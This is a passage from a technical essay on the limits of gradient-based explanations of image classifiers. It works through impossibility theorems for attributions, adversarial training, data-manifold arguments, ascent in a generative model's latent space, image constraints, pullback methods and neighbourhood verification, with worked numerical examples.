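At d = −0.15, only −0.2 is within reach, so the explanation must be negative, meaning "darken the background". At d = 0.15, it must be positive. From −0.1 to 0.1, midway between the two acceptable regions, either direction works, so the explanation may have either sign. But a continuous explanation that is negative at −0.15 and positive at 0.15 must be 0 somewhere in between, where an applicant would get no advice even though a solution is within reach.

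The check's score is d², and its gradient, 2d, varies continuously but is 0 at d = 0, where it gives no direction for recourse. The change to the nearest acceptable picture always provides recourse, but it jumps from −0.2 to 0.2 as d passes 0. Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity in such cases, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They also suggest reporting all the directions that work instead of one.

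### An ascent that starts between two peaks

Something similar can happen in gradient ascent, though this is an analogy to Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, and they do not discuss it. For example, f(x) = 2x² − x⁴ has a valley at 0 and equally high peaks at −1 and 1. The peaks could stand for two unrelated patterns that excite the same neuron. The table shows the displacements for a step size of 0.1.

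| Steps | Start at −0.01 | Start at 0 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

After 20 steps, the difference between the outer displacements is 99 times the difference between their starting points. For any fixed number of steps, the displacement of a plain ascent on a smooth function varies continuously with the starting point. Here it passes through 0 at the bottom of the valley, where the ascent cannot move even though there is higher ground on both sides. If the ascent runs until it converges, the displacement jumps from −1 to 1. Methods that fix the length of each step introduce a jump at the first step.

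Neither outer displacement is wrong, because each follows the slope at its own starting point. Running the ascent from several slightly noisy copies of the photograph would probably reveal both peaks. The claim about sensitivity still holds trivially, because the only input receives the whole displacement.

### Credits that add up

The theorem of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, concerns methods with two properties:

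- *Complete*: as before, the credits add up to the change in the response from a baseline, which may now be an average over many inputs.
- *Linear*: if the response is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input receives the credit it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input to different groups of other inputs. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), methods that satisfy both properties and a related axiom tend to produce similar credits, so their agreement is weak evidence that the credits are correct.

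If a function has one input and the baseline is 0, completeness alone determines that the credit is f(x) − f(0). Suppose f(x) = x near 1, and we want to explain the response at x = 1. If f(0) = 0, the credit is 1. If f(0) = 1, the credit is 0, and if f(0) = 3, it is −2. Raising x slightly has the same effect in all three cases, but the credit is positive, zero or negative depending on the function's value at the baseline, far from the inputs near 1.

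Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a rich enough class of models, any behaviour near an input can occur together with any credit. They use linearity to extend the one-input argument to several inputs, with the other inputs contributing nothing. Someone who sees only the credit therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input raises the response, or whether the input matters locally. The result requires only that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the models can combine the chosen local behaviour with simple linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks can.

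This theorem requires both completeness and linearity, so it does not apply to displacements, which are not complete. In the earlier example f = 3x₁ + x₂, the displacement adds up to 2 after five steps and to 4 after ten, although the responses at the starting point and the baseline do not change. Plain ascent is linear in the required sense, because on a sum of separate functions each input moves as if the others were absent.

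One could turn an ascent into credits by multiplying each small movement by the derivative at that point and adding up the results. For very small steps, these credits would add up to the rise in the response. The theorem would still not apply to them, because it requires a baseline fixed in advance, and the end point of the ascent depends on the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can detect whether sufficiently small changes to an input matter, which complete and linear methods cannot reliably do. As printed, their proposition requires a single threshold for "sufficiently small" that works for every model. No such threshold exists for all differentiable models, because some model is always flat at the input and rises steeply within the chosen distance. The result holds if the threshold can depend on the model, but then a user who sees only the gradient does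 not know over what distance it is reliable.

Their experiments suggest that for images this distance may be very short. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanations could predict the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on small tables of data, but were also close to guessing on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. This was a hard test because a single pixel has a tiny effect. A gradient step can still reliably raise the response by changing thousands of pixels together, but the result is a reason not to interpret a displacement pixel by pixel.

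### Later theorems

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation at one input gives any information about the model elsewhere. They start with all the functions that a user considers possible and that give the observed response at the input. They measure the flexibility of this set by its *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels at random points. An explanation is *informative* if ruling out the functions inconsistent with it leaves a less flexible set.

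The input gradient is not informative over the class of all differentiable functions with bounded responses. One can take whichever function best fits the random labels and change it in a tiny region around the explained input so that it has the required gradient there. The random points almost certainly lie outside that region, so the change does not worsen the fit. The same argument seems to extend to a plain ascent of K steps, because its displacement depends on the gradient at only K inputs, and one could change the function around each of them.

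Günther and colleagues also prove that counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input that the model classifies differently, are uninformative over differentiable functions. They note that in practice people may find such inputs by following the gradient. Their results concern tabular data, and they leave the implications for images to future work.

Here, "uninformative" means only that the gradient gives no guarantee about any input other than the one being explained, unless the user knows more about the model, for example that its gradients are bounded and change slowly. The gradient still ranks the features correctly by their derivatives at the explained input, and it rules out every function with a different gradient there.

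*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features across models. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model and puts every pair of features in order must then change from model to model. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core proof. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the theorem is a good reason not to treat one network's displacement as a fact about the photographs, but it is no objection to using the displacement to explain that network.

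The broadest of these results comes from Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to compute the system's output probabilities for every input, as closely as they liked. Apart from small terms, they prove that

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The prediction error is the expected logarithm of the system's perplexity, which measures how poorly the system predicts the right outputs. The complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. A system that performs a complex task well therefore has no short, completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. A displacement for one unit and one photograph is already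 such a partial explanation, and their inequality does not limit its accuracy.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Theorems 1 and 2 guarantee that every decoder fails for some function, but a decoder could still work for almost every unit in actual networks. People who studied synthetic pictures predicted responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because an observer whose predictions succeed for one function must fail for another with the same extremes, and nobody can currently tell in advance which kind of function they are looking at. This is correct for the class of functions as a whole, but training may rarely produce the functions on which people fail, which would explain their success.

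The table's entry for trained networks does not settle this. In the proof, "trained" means that a network has the lowest possible average error on some set of data, which can be invented for the proof. To obtain function A, for example, Geirhos and colleagues label each input 1 with a probability equal to A's response and 0 otherwise. They correctly point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn. They leave open whether training on photographs produces them, since an answer would require a detailed understanding of which networks training tends to find.

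Bilodeau and colleagues go a little beyond the worst case by considering models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explaining the response at x = 1. Under a condition on the baseline, the credit and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25% and 50%. For n = 2 and a baseline of 0.866 or −0.866 with equal probability, the credit is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ for about 31% of models. The failure is therefore common in this setting, but the result covers only a toy model and credits that are complete and linear.

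Theorems 1 and 2 also count an error on any possible input, and nearly all possible images look like static, so a decoder that was right about every photograph could still fail. Averaging the error over all possible images would not help, because a rich class contains functions with the same extremes, some of which stay near the lowest response almost everywhere and others near the highest. Averaging over photographs might help, but that would depend on the network and the photographs.

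Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorems also apply to explanations that show the photographs a unit responds to most. Two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere. Because the theorems apply to both photographs and synthetic pictures, they cannot explain why the photographs generally helped people more.

The guarantee for short paths is consistent with all of these theorems, because it concerns only one input and a short path and does not require the user to reconstruct the rest of the function. From x = 0.35, for example, an ascent on function A does not move, while an ascent on function B moves to the right. Each displacement correctly describes its function's sensitivity at that point, even though A and B have the same extremes. The broader claim, for every network and any number of steps, is false regardless of the theorems, because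 the function 4a − 4a² + b − 0.25b² is a counterexample.

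## Which restrictions on the model or the method make a guarantee possible?

The claim is false for some networks and some ascents, so a guarantee requires restrictions on the network or the ascent. Researchers have trained networks differently, run the ascent in coordinates learned from photographs, constrained the image, replaced the gradient with another direction, and verified a network's behaviour in a small region around one input. Some of these restrictions support proofs, but others have so far only produced better pictures.

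### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training removes many of the changes that let gradient ascent raise a response without visibly altering the picture. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against changes of length up to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then ran 200 steps of ascent with no regulariser on single units in the last layer before the class scores.

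Gradient ascent on an ordinary ResNet-50 often produced images that looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Recognisable features appeared when the model was adversarially trained, and a given unit produced the same concept whatever the starting image. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. This is better evidence than the generated images alone, because finding those photographs involves no ascent. In another experiment, the ascent stopped as soon as the chosen unit responded more strongly than any other unit in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs to photographs and left their original content recognisable.

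The cost is accuracy, especially when there are many classes.

| Dataset | Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy after adversarial changes of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) | Ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |

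The adversarially trained network is also a different model. Pictures made from it explain how that network behaves, so they are of limited use to someone who wants to understand an ordinary network they have already deployed.

Robustness alone also doesn't guarantee anything about where gradient ascent goes. Dividing a response by ten makes it ten times as robust but doesn't change the gradient's direction. To explain why robust networks produce better pictures, we need to know which input changes they have become less sensitive to.

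### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the input space. Researchers often model this part as a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, the *data manifold*. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use it to explain why robust networks have readable gradients. At any image on the manifold, they split the gradient into a part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part at right angles to it, ∇f_off. They then compare two quantities:

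off-manifold share of the gradient = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

relative off-manifold sensitivity = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

Here u is random normal noise and u_off is its part perpendicular to the manifold. The paper's first theorem is that the two quantities become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. This holds because small noise with standard deviation σ changes the response by about ∇f · u, whose average square is σ²‖∇f‖². For the off-manifold part, the average square is σ²‖∇f_off‖², so σ² cancels in the ratio.

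If the ratio is 0.1, one plain step puts 10% of its squared displacement off the manifold and 90% on changes that keep the image natural. This holds for any differentiable response, but a ratio that low is a demanding condition. Suppose 100 directions at an image lie along the manifold and the other 150,428 lead away from it. A response equally sensitive to all of them would have 99.9% of its squared gradient off the manifold. To reduce this to 10%, the response's typical rate of change along the manifold must be about 116 times its typical rate away from it. The theorem also covers only one step, and it doesn't rank the features that lie along the manifold.

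For linear models trained with a penalty on squared weights, one can prove that a gradient ascent of any length moves only in combinations of directions found in the training data. The ascent moves in the direction of the model's weights. Suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training input and the correct output equals x₁. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then fit the data equally well, but with (1, 5) an ascent puts 96% of its squared displacement on x₂. The penalty removes the 5, since setting that weight to 0 lowers the penalty without changing the predictions on the training data. In general, any part of the weights at right angles to all the training inputs adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the weights that minimize the penalized loss have no such part.

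Srinivas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. A penalty on the size of the gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart, while reducing the off-manifold part does not worsen the fit to the training data. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof, and they support it with experiments.

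Versions of ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with noise, or with adversarial training, each at many strengths. As the strength increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The gradients most resembled natural image structure at an intermediate strength. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, provided the reference for this comparison by estimating which changes would make each image more likely.

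These measurements may be less closely tied to the theorem than they appear, because they compare perturbations of a fixed size. If the on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations had the same length, a model equally sensitive to both would still have most of its gradient off the manifold, since far more directions lead away from the manifold than along it. With 100 on-manifold directions among CIFAR-10's 3,072, about 97% of the gradient would be off the manifold.

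Their second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. Suppose that every image consists of a *signal*, such as a cat or a dog, and a *distractor*, such as a background that is independent of the class. If the two parts vary independently, the likelihood of an image in class i is s_i(signal) × d(distractor). When the classes are equally common, the probability of class i is

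s_i d / Σ s_j d = s_i / Σ s_j

The distractor cancels, so the gradient on it is zero. The results on BlockMNIST showed that a trained network does not always behave this way, but adversarial training may bring it closer to doing so. When Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, an ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

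The theorem guarantees less for photograph datasets with many classes, where the background often helps to predict the class and therefore counts as signal. The arm attached to the dumbbells would also count as signal. If an entire image is signal, even the best classifier's gradient may highlight all of it.

### Ascent in the coordinates of a generative model

Another option is to leave the network alone and change the space in which the ascent moves. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use a *normalising flow*, an invertible network g that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. To explain a response to a photograph x, they compute z = g⁻¹(x), run the ascent on z, and turn the result back into an image:

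z(t+1) = z(t) + λ ∇_z f(g(z(t)))

Let J be the Jacobian of g. By the chain rule, a small step moves the image by approximately

Δx = λ JJᵀ∇f(x)

This is the earlier formula for a linear change of coordinates, except that J now varies from image to image.

An example shows why the ascent stays near natural images. Suppose images vary by about 1 along the manifold and about 0.01 across it, so a good flow is g(z) = (z₁, 0.01z₂) and JJᵀ is diag(1, 0.0001). If the classifier's gradient is (1, 100), 99.99% of the squared displacement from an ascent in pixels is across the manifold. An ascent in z moves the image in the direction (1, 0.01), so 99.99% of its squared displacement is along the manifold.

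Dombrowski and colleagues prove that something similar holds on curved manifolds. For a well-trained flow, JJᵀ shrinks the gradient in directions at right angles to the manifold. They assume that:

- The images lie in a thin layer around a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space.
- The map g between the z-space and this layer is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is also smooth.
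- The flow has learned the distribution of images well enough to produce almost nothing outside the layer.

The second assumption is stricter than it looks, because the z-space is a single connected piece and a continuous map keeps it connected, so the images must form a single piece too. If a dataset contains separate groups, the flow has to join them with images that are not in the data.

One experiment started from a celebrity's photograph that a classifier labelled "not blond" and raised the probability of "blond" to about 0.99. Ascent in pixels added what looked like unstructured noise, while ascent in the flow's latent space z produced a meaningful change. Over many photographs, both kinds of result were equally far from the training images in pixels, but the pixel-ascent results were further away in z. The nearest neighbours of the z-ascent results mostly belonged to the target class,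 and simple classifiers also recognised the new class.

These tests show that the changes are realistic and relevant to the class, but not that the classifier uses them. As with the linear change of coordinates, the ascent can alter an input the classifier ignores if that input is correlated with one the classifier uses. For example, if blond people in the photographs wore more make-up, the ascent might add make-up even if the classifier used only hair.

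Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate the advantage of altered images over heatmaps with a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. They argue that if a classifier relies on size instead of shape, its altered images will be larger squares and smaller circles, which reveal the problem. But the dataset contains no large squares, so an ascent that stayed strictly on the data manifold could not end at one. It would have to turn a small square into a large circle, and a viewer could not tell whether the classifier used size or shape. The flow might produce a large square between the two groups, but only by leaving the data manifold.

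Flows also use a lot of memory, because every layer must have as many dimensions as the image. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore offer two approximate versions with weaker guarantees, one using an autoencoder and the other a generative adversarial network. An autoencoder is invertible on the data manifold only if it is trained perfectly and its z-space has the right number of dimensions. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, has no built-in inverse, so one must search for a z that reproduces the photograph. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues) reports that most current methods for altering images in this way use diffusion models or other generators instead of flows. According to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent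 Space Traversal*, moving through a generator's z-space without accounting for how the generator bends it can produce unnatural sequences of images.

### Constraints on the image

*Feature Accentuation* and MACO use the choice of coordinates, random transformations and constraints, rather than a second model, to make pictures from ordinary networks recognisable. Neither comes with a theorem about sensitivity, but one can work out what their constraints do in simple cases.

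*Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the activity in one of the network's early layers. It runs the ascent on frequency components and averages the objective over 16 random crops at each step, with added noise. The penalty keeps the early layer's activity close to what the original photograph produced. Penalising distance in pixels instead gave faint patterns spread over the whole image, and penalising a late layer gave hallucinations.

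For small changes, without crops or frequency coordinates, the effect of the penalty follows from the singular values of the early layer's Jacobian. A plain gradient step moves along each direction v_i in proportion to σ_i(w · u_i), where w · u_i measures how much the unit's response depends on the early-layer activity that v_i changes. Among all changes that alter the early layer's activity by the same amount, the one that raises the response most moves in proportion to (w · u_i)/σ_i. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and w · u_i is the same for both directions, the first direction accounts for 90% of the squared displacement in the plain step and 10% in the second case.

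The penalty therefore reverses the early layer's own weighting, which may be why it works. *Feature Accentuation* suggests that early edge detectors amplify faint pixel differences, and if so, the penalty penalizes static heavily. But with the penalty, the displacement shows the best way to raise the response without disturbing the early layer, rather than which pixel changes the unit is most sensitive to.

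The network processes the resulting images much like natural ones, at least by the measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced. Averaged over all layers, accentuated images for a class were more similar to photographs of that class than the photographs were to one another. This is partly by construction, because the ascent starts from a photograph, the penalty keeps early-layer activations close to that photograph's, and the objective raises the class score at the output. Similarity in the middle layers would therefore be more informative.

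A human experiment tested images that strongly excited a unit but differed from its typical ones. Participants predicted which of two similar new images would excite the unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images as references, 55.9% with the photographs that excited the unit most, and 50.3% with no references. *Feature Accentuation* reports that the advantage of accentuated images is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the 2.5-point difference between the two kinds of reference is only half the standard error of either figure. The accentuated images did at least as well as the photographs, which is encouraging because earlier synthetic images usually did worse.

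*Feature Accentuation* also concludes, too strongly, that its explanations come exclusively from the model under study because it uses no generator or adversarially trained network. The frequency coordinates, the crops and the penalty all affect which changes appear. A heatmap, scaled using many other photographs, then determines where in the image those changes are visible. The paper acknowledges that revealing a misleading feature may require an image that departs further from the original, which the penalty discourages.

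For MACO, the division between model and constraint is exact when the unit is linear. Let |Z| and φ be the strength and phase of one frequency in the image, and let |W| and θ be the strength and phase of the same frequency in the unit's weights. Apart from a constant factor, the response is

Σ |W| |Z| cos(φ − θ), summed over frequencies

MACO fixes every magnitude |Z|, so the response is highest when the picture's phase φ equals the unit's phase θ at every frequency. The finished picture therefore gets its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from the photographs.

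Suppose one linear unit is ten times as sensitive to a coarse pattern as to a fine one, and another has the reverse sensitivities. If their phases match, MACO produces the same picture for both. A frequency that a unit does not respond to still appears at its usual strength, with its initial phase. The constraint therefore provably hides which frequencies a linear unit is most sensitive to, which the claim about sensitivity would require. In a deep network the phases interact, so the linear analysis no longer holds exactly, but the constraint still sets the strengths.

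Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would show how much of a picture comes from the constraint.

### Replacing the gradient with a pullback

The method of Satkiewicz and colleagues changes the direction that the ascent follows. Many layers multiply their input by weights and then by *gates* that depend on the input. A ReLU's gate, for example, is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside constant terms, one can write the whole network as f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) combines all the weights and gates for the image x. If u picks out one class score, that score is

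u · W(x)x = (W(x)ᵀu) · x

The *pullback* W(x)ᵀu contains the weights that the network effectively applies to this image. It treats the gates as fixed, whereas the gradient also includes the effect of changes in the gates. In a ReLU network the gates are constant within each cell, so the pullback and the gradient are equal there.

The pullback and the gradient can differ sharply in other networks. SiLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, outputs zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its pullback factor is the gate, σ(z), and its gradient factor is σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = −2 these are 0.12 and −0.09, so following the pullback would raise z and lower the output. Satkiewicz and colleagues show that a step along the pullback raises the score if W(x) stays fixed, but this example shows that the score can fall when the gates change.

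One method softens the gates in ReLU networks to obtain something different from the gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, but on the backward pass each ReLU's gate becomes Φ(z/τ), where z is the ReLU's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. A ReLU with an input of −0.3 then has a gate of 0.31 instead of 0. The method softens max-pooling layers similarly, so that values close to the largest also receive part of the signal. The idea is that a ReLU that is only just off would often be on for similar images.

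Suppose that a response is ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1.5) and that x = 1.2. The gradient is 1, so gradient ascent moves x up towards the peak at 1.5. The softened pullback is

Φ(2) − 4Φ(−0.5) = 0.98 − 1.23 = −0.26

after rounding, so it moves x down and lowers the response. However, if the inputs to the two ReLUs fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average response would indeed slope downwards at this point. For any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the softened pullback is exactly the gradient of such an average. In deeper networks this is only an approximation, which requires the units to fluctuate independently.

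The average also has finite curvature, so with one hidden layer the short-path guarantee applies to it, but not to the original ReLU network when the path crosses cell borders. There is no corresponding proof for the deep networks that Satkiewicz and colleagues tested, and five steps of length 20 would almost certainly be too long for such a proof to cover.

Their evidence comes from an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that compared ordinary ascent with PullbackAscent, which follows the softened pullback. Both methods took the same number of steps, of the same length. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

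| Measure | GradientAscent | PullbackAscent | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 29.5 | 5.4 | Lower |
| Max-sensitivity | 1.27 | 0.24 | Lower |
| Focus (concentration on the target class in a mosaic of images) | 0.58 | 0.73 | Higher |
| Random Logit | 0.002 | 0.212 | Lower |

Infidelity also fell by a factor of 3.3 on VGG11, another convolutional network, and by a factor of 2.8 on a vision transformer, though Focus hardly changed on the transformer. Across three networks, four explanation methods and five measures (excluding Random Logit), replacing gradients with pullbacks improved 46 of 60 results, worsened seven and was inconclusive for the other seven.

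On ResNet-50, most of the improvement comes from softening rather than from the ascent. A single softened step has an infidelity of 6.0 and a max-sensitivity of 0.12. Four more steps improve the explanation's infidelity slightly but about double its max-sensitivity. The extra steps help more on the other networks, reducing infidelity from 15.9 to 5.6 on VGG11 and from 6.2 to 1.6 on the transformer. The amount of softening also matters. Lowering τ from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the infidelity of the softened pullback on ResNet-50 from 6.0 to 25.5.

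Random Logit measures the correlation between the explanation for the correct class and the explanation for another class chosen at random. A high score may mean that a method produces much the same picture for every target class. Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that PullbackAscent reuses features that classes share and reshapes what is already in the photograph, so a higher score may partly reflect this shared structure.

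The reply is plausible. Two unrelated patches of static also have a correlation near 0, so GradientAscent's excellent score does not show that its pictures contain meaningful information about their classes. A correlation of 0.212 is also weak. But a method that sharpened the edges in every photograph would score badly too, and Random Logit cannot distinguish between the two explanations. One could test them by comparing related classes, such as two breeds of dog, with unrelated ones. If shared features are responsible, the correlation should be clearly higher for the related classes.

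For a guarantee that holds at any depth, one can average the response over noise in the input. If f always lies between 0 and 1, let f̂(x) be the average of f(x + u), where u is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. Differentiating the normal density twice gives a limit on how fast the gradient of f̂ can change:

β ≤ 0.48/σ²

This holds for every network, with or without ReLUs, and for any number of inputs. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of f̂, whose length can't exceed 0.4/σ. The guarantee of a 10% relative error therefore covers a path of at most about 0.08σ, or 0.04 when σ is 0.5. This best case is about 100 times the distance estimated earlier for an ordinary ResNet-18. A smaller gradient shortens the path in proportion. The guarantee also concerns the averaged response, which may differ considerably from the network's response to the photograph itself. Estimating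 the gradient of the averaged response from a limited number of noisy copies adds error.

### Verifying a neighbourhood

Verification software can prove facts about the original network without averaging. It computes limits on the values that each layer can reach for all inputs within a fixed distance of one image. If no ReLU can switch on or off within these limits, the whole region lies within one cell, and the short-path guarantee holds with an error of 0 for any plain ascent that stays inside the region.

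In the earlier example f = 4 min(a, 0.3) + b, the only border is at a = 0.3, so a verifier could certify any radius below 0.3 around (0, 0). Seven steps of size 0.01 reach (0.28, 0.07), which is 0.289 from the start, and the eighth crosses the border. The displacement after seven steps has the same 4 to 1 ratio as the gradient.

A verifier could also help to prove that one set of features matters more than the rest. Hsieh and colleagues score an explanation by measuring the smallest change that alters the predicted class, once when only the top-ranked features may change and once when only the remaining features may. This distance should be short in the first case and long in the second. Their adversarial attack can prove that a distance is short but not that it is long, which a verifier could prove.

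Suppose an attack changes the class by moving only the top k features a distance of 0.5, and a verifier proves that no change of length 0.8 to the other features changes the class. By this measure, the model is certainly more sensitive to the top k features than to the others at that image. One could compare this certified set with the features that an ascent moved most, without trusting the ascent to identify the sensitive ones.

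*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) builds an explanation from verified limits. The method computes an upper limit on how far any other class's score could exceed the predicted class's score within the region. It then recomputes the limit with a group of pixels held fixed, and rates the group as more important the more the limit falls.

For example, let the other class's lead be −1 + 3δ₁ + δ₂, where each change δ is between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest possible lead is −0.2. It falls to −0.8 if the first pixel is fixed and to −0.4 if the second is fixed, so their importances are 0.6 and 0.2. For a linear score, this method ranks the pixels in the same order as the sizes of the derivatives. For other scores, it can also reveal effects that the gradient at the image misses. It covers every input in the region, including those that random sampling would probably never try.

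Even correct upper limits can rank the groups in the wrong order if they are loose, because subtracting one upper limit from another does not give a guaranteed value. If the true largest leads are 5 with all pixels free and 3 with one group fixed, that group's importance is 2. Upper limits of 5.5 and 5 would both be correct, but they would give an importance of 0.5.

The limits tend to get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose that two values each lie between −1 and 1 and that every layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Neither value can exceed 1.41, but a verifier that tracks each value separately multiplies its limit by 1.41 at every layer and reaches 32 after ten layers. Better verifiers avoid this error by tracking how values depend on one another, but they take longer and usually still lose precision at each ReLU that might be on or off. An exact answer may require checking every on/off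 combination of these ReLUs, and 40 of them have about a trillion combinations.

Network size limits verification. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues could verify only small networks in full, such as classifiers for handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. For a full-sized ImageNet classifier, they estimated the range of values at an intermediate layer by sampling and verified only the layers after it, so the result is not guaranteed to cover the whole region. A smaller radius leaves fewer ReLUs undecided and makes verification easier, but it shortens the ascent that the certificate covers. Each certificate applies to only one image, so explaining 1,000 photographs would take 1,000 verifications.
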